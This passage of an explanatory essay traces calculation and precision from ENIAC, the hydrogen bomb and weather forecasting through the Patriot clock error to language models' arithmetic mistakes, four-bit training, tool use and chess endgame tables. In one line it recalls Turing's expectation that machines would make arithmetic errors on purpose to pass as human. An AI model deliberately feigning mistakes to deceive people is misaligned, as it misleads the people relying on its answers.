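| Person with a desk calculator | About 20 hours | 40,000 hours |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | 500 hours |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | About 17 hours |

A hundred women working 48 hours a week would have needed more than eight weeks for such a table. Other sources give somewhat different times. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours by hand, and *Faster, Faster* gives at least several hours by hand and about 20 minutes on the analyser. Even if the hand calculation took 12 hours, ENIAC was more than a thousand times faster than a person. These figures exclude setup, and at first it could take weeks to set up a new kind of problem on ENIAC with switches and cables.

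ENIAC's advantage here was speed. It worked with ten-digit numbers and the women already calculated to ten places, so it was no more precise than they were. Given enough time, they could have produced the same tables, apart from the mistakes that tired people make. ENIAC made mistakes too. With 19,000 vacuum tubes, it broke down often, and in its early years it ran for only short periods without error.

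ENIAC also came too late to help win the war. The Army accepted it in July 1946, almost a year after the fighting ended, and Seidel (1996), in *From Mars to Minerva*, notes that it had missed its intended purpose. It later became the main machine the Army and Air Force used to compute ballistic tables, but its first users had already been working on something much more consequential than artillery.

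### The hydrogen bomb

ENIAC's first calculation was for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to know whether an atomic explosion could ignite a cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and whether the deuterium would keep burning by itself. His proposed weapon was known as the Super. *Teller's Technical Nemeses* (Fitzpatrick, 1998) describes how Teller's group first tried to work out the theory by hand and found it far more complicated than they had expected. Von Neumann, who knew both Los Alamos and the ENIAC project, arranged to try the calculation on ENIAC.

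He once estimated that 100 people calculating by hand would need four years to solve the Super problem. Hiring more people would have had limited benefit. The work on a firing table divides easily, because one woman can calculate a trajectory without waiting for another's result. In a simulated explosion, each part of the material affects its neighbours a moment later, so the team has to finish one moment before anyone can start the next. *Faster, Faster* argues more generally that nobody could effectively coordinate a team of human computers beyond a certain size, and that ENIAC overcame this limit.

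But ENIAC could not really solve the Super problem either. In 1945 and 1946 it ran only the ignition part of the problem, in one dimension, and the scientists had to leave out several physical effects because the machine had so little memory. It could hold at most twenty ten-digit numbers, and multiplying or dividing tied up some of that storage. Punched cards provided as much extra storage as needed, but they were slow to read and write. The results did not settle whether the Super would ignite.

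In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and C. J. Everett grew tired of waiting for a better computer and tried a simplified version of the calculation with slide rules and desk calculators. Their results looked unfavourable, though they couldn't be certain. The breakthrough came early in 1951, when Ulam and Teller thought of a different design, which was also easier to calculate. Computers then helped show that it would probably work, and the United States tested it successfully in November 1952. Nobody ran a full calculation of the original Super until the late 1960s.

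Fitzpatrick argues that the shortage of computing power held back the hydrogen bomb. The shortage did leave Teller's group unable to tell whether their design would work, as Teller complained to von Neumann in May 1950. But they later abandoned that design. A faster machine in 1946 might have saved them years, mainly by showing that they needed a different design, which someone would still have had to devise.

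This is still the clearest early example of calculation adding to strategic capability, because the later computers helped produce a weapon that changed relations between the great powers. But they were part of a programme that already had the physicists, nuclear materials and money.

### Weather forecasts by hand and by machine

Weather forecasting involves the same kind of step-by-step calculation, but the equations describe an entire atmosphere. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, published the first serious attempt in 1922. He divided the air over central Europe into blocks, took observations from a morning in May 1910 and calculated by hand how the pressure would change over the next six hours. His answer for one place was a rise of 145 millibars. A violent storm changes the pressure by only a fraction of that, and the actual pressure hardly changed that day.

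Richardson's absurd figure came from his starting data. He did the arithmetic alone, while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, but when the meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the forecast on a computer, he got almost exactly the same result. In the real atmosphere wind and pressure are closely balanced. Small errors in the measured winds upset this balance in the data and produce enormous false changes in pressure. When Lynch adjusted the data to restore the balance, the predicted change shrank to about one millibar.

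According to EBSCO's *Meteorologists Make the First Computerized Weather Prediction*, von Neumann's group found that Richardson's approximations also tended to magnify small errors very quickly, so a longer forecast would probably have failed even with better data. More exact arithmetic would have fixed neither the data nor the approximations. Speed was also an obstacle. Richardson estimated that about 64,000 people would have to calculate together to finish a forecast in time to be useful, according to Guinness World Records' *First computer-assisted weather forecast*.

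In 1950 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney borrowed ENIAC for just over a month and made four 24-hour forecasts. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjörtoft and von Neumann, 1950) describes their method, which used a single equation much simpler than Richardson's. It treats the atmosphere as one layer and assumes that each parcel of air keeps its spin, including the spin it has from the Earth's rotation, as the wind carries it along. Richardson's equations allow fast waves that matter little to the weather but force the calculation to advance in steps of 15 minutes or less, nearly a hundred for one day. The simpler equation excludes those waves, and steps of three hours gave practically the same forecasts as steps of one hour.

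ENIAC's memory limited the number of places at which it could represent the weather, so these were 736 kilometres apart. Each forecast took about 24 hours, so ENIAC only just kept pace with the weather. The four forecasts needed about a million multiplications and divisions in total. At the speeds Weik gives, these would have taken less than seven hours even if all of them had been divisions, the slower operation. The group used about 100,000 punched cards, and reading, printing and sorting them took up much of the remaining time. ENIAC could calculate far faster than it could move numbers in and out, so its bandwidth and memory limited how much arithmetic it could do.

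The forecasts were mixed. The group called the one for 5 January 1949 "uniformly poor" because it moved a storm over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape. The forecasts for 30 and 31 January correctly predicted several large changes in the winds over Europe and North America.

Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated all four forecasts and compared them with "persistence", the assumption that tomorrow's weather will match today's. Only one forecast clearly beat persistence on the average size of the errors in the height of the pressure surface. Three did substantially better than persistence, and the January 5 forecast did about as well, on a score based on the slopes of that surface, which largely determine the winds. The second measure is probably more informative about weather, but neither suggests that the machine had solved the problem of forecasting.

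Lynch's laptop ran the main part of a forecast in about 30 milliseconds, some three million times faster than ENIAC, and his software normally works to about 16 digits where ENIAC had ten. In his recreated forecast, the storm of 5 January still moved too slowly and lost its shape. He used a later reconstruction of the 1949 observations, so the two runs were not identical, but their similar errors make it unlikely that rounding was the cause. Charney's group blamed the widely spaced grid and the simplified equation, and a slightly different form of the same equation later gave better forecasts.

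Von Neumann thought that repeating the ENIAC work by hand would have taken one person five years, too long for the result to be useful as a forecast. Two years later a new computer at Princeton could produce the same prediction in five minutes, and within about five years of the ENIAC experiment national weather services were using computer forecasts daily.

### Rounding and the forecast horizon

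In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered by accident why it would be difficult to forecast the weather further and further ahead, even with better computers. He was running a simplified model of the weather with twelve variables, and wanted to examine part of an earlier run more closely. He restarted it from the middle by typing in numbers from a printout. The computer had stored 0.506127, but the printout gave only 0.506 to save space.

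Lorenz went for coffee. When he came back an hour later, the machine had simulated about two months of weather, and the results looked nothing like those of the earlier run. At first he suspected a faulty vacuum tube. Then he compared the two runs and saw that they had begun almost identically and that the difference between them had doubled about every four simulated days.

The growth of such a difference is easy to calculate. Let δ be the initial error and suppose the error always grows at a rate λ in proportion to its current size. After a time t it has become:

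error = δe^(λt)

The forecast is no longer useful once the error reaches some tolerable limit, Δ. If this happens at time T, then δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Lorenz's rounding error was 0.000127, about one part in 4,000 of the number he typed. An error has to double about twelve times to grow 4,000-fold, which takes about 48 days if it doubles every four days. This agrees well with his account, in which the two runs lost all resemblance during the second month.

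Real weather is less forgiving than Lorenz's model. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347 per day. One more correct digit in the starting data makes δ ten times smaller, and the horizon moves back by:

(ln 10)/λ = 2.303/0.347 ≈ 6.6 days

The next 6.6 days require another tenfold improvement, so precision buys time at a steeply rising price.

The initial error also includes measurement errors and gaps in the data. A weather station measures temperature to perhaps a tenth of a degree, and much of the ocean has no station at all. If rounding were the only source of error, a computer carrying 16 digits could produce useful forecasts for more than three months ahead at this rate. Once the rounding error is much smaller than the measurement error, additional digits add almost no accuracy. In 2021 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of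 the world's leading models, switched most of its forecast calculations from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers. Its forecasts were about as accurate as before, and it used the computing time it saved to represent the atmosphere in more layers.

There may also be a limit that better measurement can't overcome. The formula assumes that errors grow at the same rate whatever their scale, but errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms. In 1969 Lorenz considered what happens when an error has to spread from small swirls of air to larger ones. Suppose it takes a time τ to reach the largest swirls from swirls half their size, and that each earlier stage is shorter by a factor of 0.63, which is the theoretical value for ordinary turbulence. Even if the error begins in infinitely small swirls, the total time is only:

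τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

Each halving of the smallest feature that instruments can observe then extends the forecast by less than the previous halving did, and the horizon never passes 2.7τ. Estimates usually put the horizon for day-to-day weather outside the tropics at around two weeks. The real atmosphere may not behave like this at every scale, because the largest weather systems are too flat and wide to follow the rules of ordinary turbulence.

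Neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts made with Google DeepMind's GraphCast until the forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the average error after ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

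Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The result could still mean that much longer forecasts are possible in principle, but much of the adjustment to the starting conditions apparently compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same conditions into another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the largest improvement was only 21 per cent, after four days.

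Learned models may also be unsuited to this test. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather extremely small initial errors and found that it did not reproduce the rapid early error growth seen in physics-based models. A model in which small errors hardly grow will make the weather look more predictable than it is, so the 2025 experiment is weak evidence against a two-week limit.

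### The Patriot missile at Dhahran

Errors in a weather forecast grow however well the program is written. A much simpler error contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit their barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery that should have defended them did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

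The computer counted time in tenths of a second since someone had last switched it on. The count was a whole number and therefore exact. To predict a missile's position, however, the computer had to convert the count into seconds, which meant multiplying by one tenth, whose binary digits (0.000110011001100…) never end. The computer's registers, where it kept numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long. If one bit holds the sign, there are 23 left for the fraction, and cutting off the rest leaves:

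838,860 / 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046…

This is too small by about 0.0000000954, an error of less than one part in a million. But 100 hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO gives 0.3433 seconds for the same running time. A Scud travels at about five times the speed of sound, so a third of a second matters. After the radar first detected a possible missile, the computer calculated a small region of sky, the range gate, in which to look for it next, and ignored everything outside. The gate was 687 metres out of place, according to GAO. That distance implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second, but at the Scud speed given in the report, 3,750 miles per hour, the error would be about 575 metres. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the system lost its target after about 20 hours of continuous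 running and the battery had run for five times as long.

To predict where a missile will be, the computer mainly needs the interval between two radar readings, so if both times were slow by a third of a second, the errors should have cancelled. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 why they did not. Programmers had earlier added a more accurate time conversion to the software, but not everywhere it was needed, so the computer was subtracting a time with the old error from a time without it. This partial fix was worse than leaving the old conversion in place throughout.

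On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows steadily and the system fails at 50 per cent, so a simple proportion would have given the 20-hour limit, but nobody worked it out at the time. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long, because the Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours at each site.

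Programmers corrected the software by 16 February. Five days later the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have removed the error by restarting the system every few hours, with each restart taking 60 to 90 seconds.

The Scud also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, and killed more Americans than any other attack of the war. An accurate clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but the interceptor might still have missed. The failure did not change who won, and the fighting stopped three days later.

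The Patriot's error grew in proportion to its running time. With one more correct decimal digit in the stored tenth, the battery could have run for about 200 hours before losing its target, and with two more it could have run for 2,000. In weather forecasting, each of the first two extra digits adds only 6.6 days, and the atmosphere may not allow even that. Precision is useful where the model is right and errors do not multiply, as with a clock.

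## Language models that make arithmetic mistakes

Investigators could trace the Patriot's error to one stored fraction because its computer worked directly on a count of tenths of a second. A language model can get an ordinary sum wrong while running on hardware that adds and multiplies almost perfectly, and no single stored fraction explains the mistake.

Language models make arithmetic mistakes by accident, but the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to make them on purpose, to pass as human. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He remarked that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man who was pretending to be the machine. In Turing's sample conversation, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers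 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721, so the player has forgotten to carry a one.

### Why exact hardware does not give exact sums

A language model writes one token at a time. It turns each token it has read into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a score for every token it could write next. If someone asks for 2,347 × 5,168, the processor may perform billions of multiplications without multiplying those two numbers. It multiplies the model's weights by the numbers in the lists, and the results make some digits more likely to come next than others. The processor has usually done this arithmetic correctly even when the model writes the wrong digit.

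A model may remember short sums from its training data, but there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, so it needs a general method for longer ones. To see what such a method involves, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₀, b₁, b₂, b₃. The total for column k of the answer is:

t_k = Σ a_i b_(k−i) + carry from column k − 1

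The digit c_k is the last digit of this total, and whatever stands in front of it carries over to the next column. For 2,347 × 5,168:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| 1 | 7×6 + 4×8 = 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 |
| 2 | 7×1 + 4×6 + 3×8 = 55 | 7 | 62 | 2 |
| 3 | 7×5 + 4×1 + 3×6 + 2×8 = 73 | 6 | 79 | 9 |
| 4 | 4×5 + 3×1 + 2×6 = 35 | 7 | 42 | 2 |
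| 5 | 3×5 + 2×1 = 17 | 4 | 21 | 1 |
| 6 | 2×5 = 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 7 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column, read from the bottom up, gives 12,129,296. The 9 in column 3 depends on four products and on a carry that depends on six other products. If the first factor ended in 8 instead of 7, five of the eight digits in the answer would change.

People write the answer from the right, so each carry is ready when they need it. A language model normally writes from the left, so it has to allow for carries from columns it hasn't written yet.

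### Teaching a network to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn the method at all. They trained a very small transformer, with two layers, on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers backwards so the network could produce the units first, as a person does.

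With ordinary training on only questions and answers, the network got about 81 per cent of the digits right but only about 1 per cent of the complete products. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. Neither longer training nor a network with twelve layers helped.

A second two-layer network got all its test problems right. Its training examples at first included the working, so 12 × 34 came with 48, 360 and their total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of working, until only the question and the answer were left. By then the network was doing the intermediate steps internally. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results it needed for the next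 digit. The researchers could use a simple formula to estimate the column total t_k from the network's internal activity, but the formula was much less accurate on the network that had failed.

Another network, trained without any working but with an extra penalty for getting the column totals wrong, reached 99 per cent accuracy. So even a tiny transformer can hold a reliable method for this task, but ordinary training did not produce it. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which should reduce the error. A middle digit becomes predictable only once several products are available together, so there may be no small step that leads towards the reliable method.

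Large commercial models have far more weights and training data, so the experiment can't show how they multiply. It does explain how a program can learn part of an algorithm and then fail to learn the rest.

### Slipped columns and missed carries

Addition is easier, since each column needs only two digits and a carry. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length and write just the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Gemma 3 27B. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Rewording the question did not help much.

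Most of the errors were of two kinds. In misalignment errors, the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In carry errors, the model carries a one from a column that adds up to only 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. Together, these account for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

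Some of the misalignment probably comes from the way models divide numbers into tokens. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, the shift was most often three places, a full token. But models that read one digit at a time misaligned numbers more often overall, so giving every digit its own token would not obviously solve the problem.

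Borderline carries seem to fail more or less independently. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A sum of two 75-digit numbers contains about 15 borderline carries. If p, the chance of getting each one wrong, is 2 per cent, the model would get about 74 per cent of such sums right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for these errors, based on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small model. A carry is always a whole number, but the model's internal activity seems to represent it as a quantity that varies continuously. Suppose three numbers end in 42, 31 and 25. The tens add up to 9 and the units to 8, so the pressure to carry into the hundreds column is:

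9/10 + 8/100 = 0.98

The carry is the whole part of this number, which is 0. If the last number ended in 27 instead, the pressure would be exactly 1.00 and the carry would be 1. A little noise in the model's estimate is enough to make it confuse the two cases, and its errors cluster where the pressure is close to a whole number. In this respect the model is more like the differential analyser, with its turning shafts, than like ENIAC. The researchers could often recover the correct digit from the model's internal activity even when the model wrote the wrong one.

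### Multiplication in the models of 2026

The models in *AI-rithmetic* date from 2025 or earlier. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested some newer models on multiplication. They measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, so two four-digit numbers without zeros score 8 × 8 = 64. They fitted a curve to each model's results. The percentages below come from those curves at four problem sizes, for numbers typed as digits and containing no zeros.

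| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 4 × 5 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 22% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 12% | Under 1% |

These are smoothed estimates, but the drop is far steeper than independent slips would produce. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If GPT-5.4 were just equally likely to slip at each product, it should still get more than half of the five-digit problems right. It probably has no method that works at that length, at least when it answers quickly. The models could identify the numbers more than 99 per cent of the time, even from images or audio, so they weren't misreading the questions.

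Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on problems of these sizes. It began to fail only at around ten digits by ten, as in 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It took more than an hour on each set of problems, while the others took minutes, and wrote at least ten times as many tokens. Much of the extra text presumably consisted of written calculations, which let a model store intermediate results in its context window, as a person does on paper.

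Written working helps only if each step is right. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B, another small model, multiplying 62 by 79 by long multiplication. It correctly found 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training that rewarded correct steps, it got the sum right.

Arithmetic errors are easiest to diagnose in small models. In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (*Close enough?*) tested five models with roughly one to three billion weights on 16,991 multiplications, without letting them write out any working. The best model got 60.8 per cent right and the worst 25 per cent. Wrong answers from one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still odd or even as it should have been 92.7 per cent of the time, about twice as often as chance would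 predict. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, a typical error of this kind would be 5,425. The model could apparently estimate the size of the answer and determine whether a digit was odd or even without working out the digit itself.

The pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent from Llama and Gemma, so it doesn't hold for language models in general. The noisy-carry explanation also didn't fit these multiplications. Carries are much larger in multiplication, as the table for 2,347 × 5,168 shows, and errors in several products can combine in one digit.

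### Networks that run on four bits

Language models do not need exact arithmetic for the things they do well, and engineers have been using less precise numbers to save time and memory. NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a format that stores each number in four bits, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To cover a useful range, the format gives each group of 16 numbers a shared eight-bit multiplier and applies a further multiplier to the whole table of numbers.

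Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.3. A multiplier of 0.05 lets the format represent it exactly, as 6 × 0.05. A weight of 0.12 would need the value 2.4, which the format doesn't have, so the computer stores 2 and the weight becomes 0.10. That error of one sixth is far larger than the rounding error in a 64-bit number.

NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in this four-bit format and compared it with the same model trained mostly in eight bits. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the four-bit version scored 62.58 per cent and the eight-bit version 62.62. The four-bit version was slightly ahead on average in mathematics and about three points behind in programming, a gap that NVIDIA suspects was partly noise in the tests.

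Training broke down when the engineers used four bits in every layer, so they kept about 16 per cent of the main layers in 16 bits, mostly those near the end of the network. They also kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many of the changes made during training are too small for the four-bit format to record. They rounded the signals used to update the weights up or down at random. A value of 2.4, for example, becomes 2 six times out of ten and 3 four times out of ten, so the average is still 2.4.

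Later results suggest that four-bit arithmetic works for larger models too. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that four-bit training raised the model's prediction error by less than 0.4 per cent on average compared with 16 bits. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a related model to eight bits late in training reduced its prediction error but brought no lasting improvement on tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares finished models running in 16 and four bits. One of them solved 52.2 per cent of the problems in a software-repair test at both precisions. At four bits, it scored 2.4 points lower on a test of command-line work and 1.9 points higher on a test of office tasks.

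NVIDIA sells the chips that make four-bit arithmetic fast, so it has an interest in these results. But the Chinese company DeepSeek has also adopted four-bit numbers, in a different format. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's model uses four-bit weights in its "experts", the specialised blocks that take up much of the model's memory.

A network can tolerate such rough numbers because each output depends on many weights, whose rounding errors partly cancel. Von Neumann had a similar idea about the brain's imprecise signals. Extra digits might still help with sums, and Bie and colleagues mention higher numerical precision among the remedies other researchers have proposed. But rounding alone would not make a model shift a number by three places, or get the tens digit wrong while keeping it even.

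An AI system is not automatically as precise as its hardware. The hardware performs the operations on the network's weights exactly, but whether the answer is exact depends on what the network has learned to do with those operations.

### Giving the model a calculator

A language model can regain exactness by writing a short program, which the computer runs on the actual digits of the problem. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with this ability, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall substantially as the numbers grew. It still made occasional mistakes, either by calculating without a program or by copying the program's answer incorrectly.

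Code also helps with harder calculations if the model chooses a suitable method. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested models on counting problems about diagrams of grids, such as how many ways there are to join all the points without forming a closed loop. A grid of three by three points has 192 such arrangements, which a program can list one by one. A grid of six by six has more than 32 trillion, which would take nine hours to list at a billion per second. The main model in the study used a nineteenth-century formula that calculates the number without listing the arrangements. Across all the counting tasks, it got 93 per cent right when it wrote code from the diagram and 96 per cent when it received the grid as text.

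Many current models readily use code. *E-Bench* (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks with real products and found that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used code in 99 per cent of them, Grok 4.5 in 95 per cent and Kimi K3 in 94 per cent. Most of this code was probably not for arithmetic, since a program can also replace a long series of separate requests to other software. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations and have become better at arithmetic, although they still make mistakes. The length of the numbers hardly matters when a model uses tools, but without them the models of 2026 range from GPT-5.4, which struggles with four-digit multiplication, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can multiply numbers of about nine digits if it has plenty of time.

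A person and a model using the same calculator get the same digits, so giving them equal tools removes the machine's advantage in precision. They still differ in how long they take to use the tool. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so two ten-digit numbers carry about 66. At the 10 bits per second typical of human behaviour, a person takes about seven seconds to enter them and about as long again to copy out the 20-digit result. A model can usually write the necessary line of code in a second or two, and it can pass the result to the next step of the program without copying it out.

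Thirteen seconds matters little for one multiplication. For a million, the person would write a program too, and the calculation would then take equally long for both. The model would still finish sooner by whatever time it saved writing the program, and it would save time again whenever the task changed. The advantage has therefore moved from precision to the bandwidth and latency of the connection between the problem solver and the calculator.

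How much this is worth depends on how often people avoid calculations because they are tedious, as Licklider did when choosing research problems. An accountant may check only a sample of invoices, while a model that can run code could check all of them, which could be valuable even though the accountant's calculator is just as accurate. But the accountant can also ask the model to check them all. Exact calculation gives an AI system little power over people who have similar tools, and cheap calculators have been available to nearly everyone for half a century.

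## Chess endgame tables: perfect play from memory

Near the end of a chess game, a program can look up results that were calculated in advance. An endgame table covers every possible arrangement of a few pieces and records who wins with best play and how far away the win is. To choose a move, the program looks up each position it could reach and picks the best. It never makes a mistake in these endings, although the table contains no chess strategy.

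### Working backwards from checkmate

Builders make the tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. The ending of king and rook against a lone king is small enough to illustrate this. Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). With the white king on b6, the white rook on h8 and the black king on b8, Black is in checkmate, because the rook attacks all of row 8 and the white king guards every square the black king could reach on row 7.

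The program finds every checkmate and marks it 0, then looks for positions that lead to one:

| White king | Rook | Black king | To move | What happens | White moves to mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6 | h8 | b8 | Black | Checkmate | 0 |
| b6 | h1 | b8 | White | The rook goes to h8 | 1 |
| b6 | h1 | a8 | Black | The only legal move is to b8 | 1 |
| c6 | h1 | a8 | White | The king goes to b6 | 2 |

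If d is the number of moves White still needs, the rule is:

White to move: d = 1 + the smallest d that White can reach

Black to move: d = the largest d that Black can reach

White needs only one winning move, so when it is White's turn, the program marks a position as won if any move leads to a marked position. When it is Black's turn, it marks the position only if every legal move leads to a marked one. The program repeats this until a round adds no new positions, which for king and rook against a lone king happens after mate in 16. Any unmarked position is a draw, for instance because Black can take the rook at once.

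In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) compare the method to how a child who finds squares easy but square roots hard might work. The child squares every number that might come up, lists the results, and then finds square roots by reading the list in reverse. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used endgame tables to think about what kinds of program people could safely rely on.

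Working backwards also saves an enormous amount of calculation. With queen against rook, the side with the queen can win the rook or give mate within 31 moves. If White had ten sensible moves each turn and Black five, there would be about 10⁵² ways to play those 31 moves. But these sequences are all made up of the same few million positions, and working backwards solves each position only once.

### From five pieces to eight

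Four pieces could stand on the board in 64⁴ ways, or nearly 17 million. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters, and the two kings can never stand next to each other. That leaves 462 different placements of the kings. With 64 squares each for queen and rook, and either side to move, the table needs:

462 × 64 × 64 × 2 ≈ 3.8 million entries

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories began building such tables in the mid-1970s. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, his set covered positions with up to five pieces, or six if there were no pawns. The computer looks up each position by number, so the table doesn't have to store the position itself. Later builders saved more space by numbering positions more economically. *Space Efficient Indexing* (2000) describes one such scheme, by Eugene Nalimov.

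Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 60 and adds new combinations of pieces. The approximate sizes below are for Syzygy, a compact format that the programmer Ronald de Man released in 2013.

| Pieces, including kings | Storage |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Just under 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 17 terabytes |
| 8 | 2,000 terabytes (de Man's estimate) |

The Syzygy tables for up to seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions and use only about a third of a bit for each. The results compress well partly because, like English text, they are largely predictable. For example, a side with an extra queen usually wins. The tables also leave out details that a short search can recover. Even so, a person taking in 10 bits per second would need more than 400,000 years to read them.

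Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables, though the researcher Marc Bourzutschky has calculated part of them. The whole game has more than 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many for any table.

### Experts against the table

Thompson took his queen-against-rook table to a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. The program had the rook and always made the move that delayed defeat longest. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to beat it. Michie and Johnston report that both men failed after many attempts, even though every position they reached was a win for them. Players learn to keep the rook close to its king in this ending, but the program repeatedly separated the two pieces. When the men asked why it had made a move, the only answer they got was that the move was in the table.

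In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried the same ending against Belle, Thompson's chess computer. Under the rules, the game would be a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The table shows that 31 are always enough, so he had 19 to spare. According to DavidMMIX's notes in *Browne v Belle*, Browne gave up after 45 moves and conceded the draw. He came better prepared to a rematch and won the rook on move 50, according to the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*. His last 16 moves repeatedly used zugzwang, in which a player would be safe if he didn't have to move.

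Browne's win shows that a person could learn to beat perfect defence, though in far more moves than the table requires. The contest would have been less interesting if both sides had used the table, since any beginner could then have played perfectly, or if neither had, since Belle could not have calculated 31 moves ahead by searching.

A few years later, Thompson's tables disproved a claim that had stood since 1851. The chess writers Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had described a position in which a king and knight near a corner could hold out against two bishops, and every authority since had accepted it. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), in the endgame magazine *EG*, reported that the bishops win from that position and from almost every other, though they may need 66 moves. The magazine's editor, John Roycroft, had come close to this result in 1972, when he showed how to drive the defender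 out of the corner but couldn't tell whether the defender would then reach safety in another one.

Roycroft divided the win into five phases. He could explain most of them, but the fourth took about 23 moves that were in no book, and he described parts of it as having "excruciating slowness and mystery". Because the win could take 66 moves and the rules allowed only 50, FIDE, the world chess federation, later allowed extra moves for this ending and a few others. It went back to 50 for all of them in 1992.

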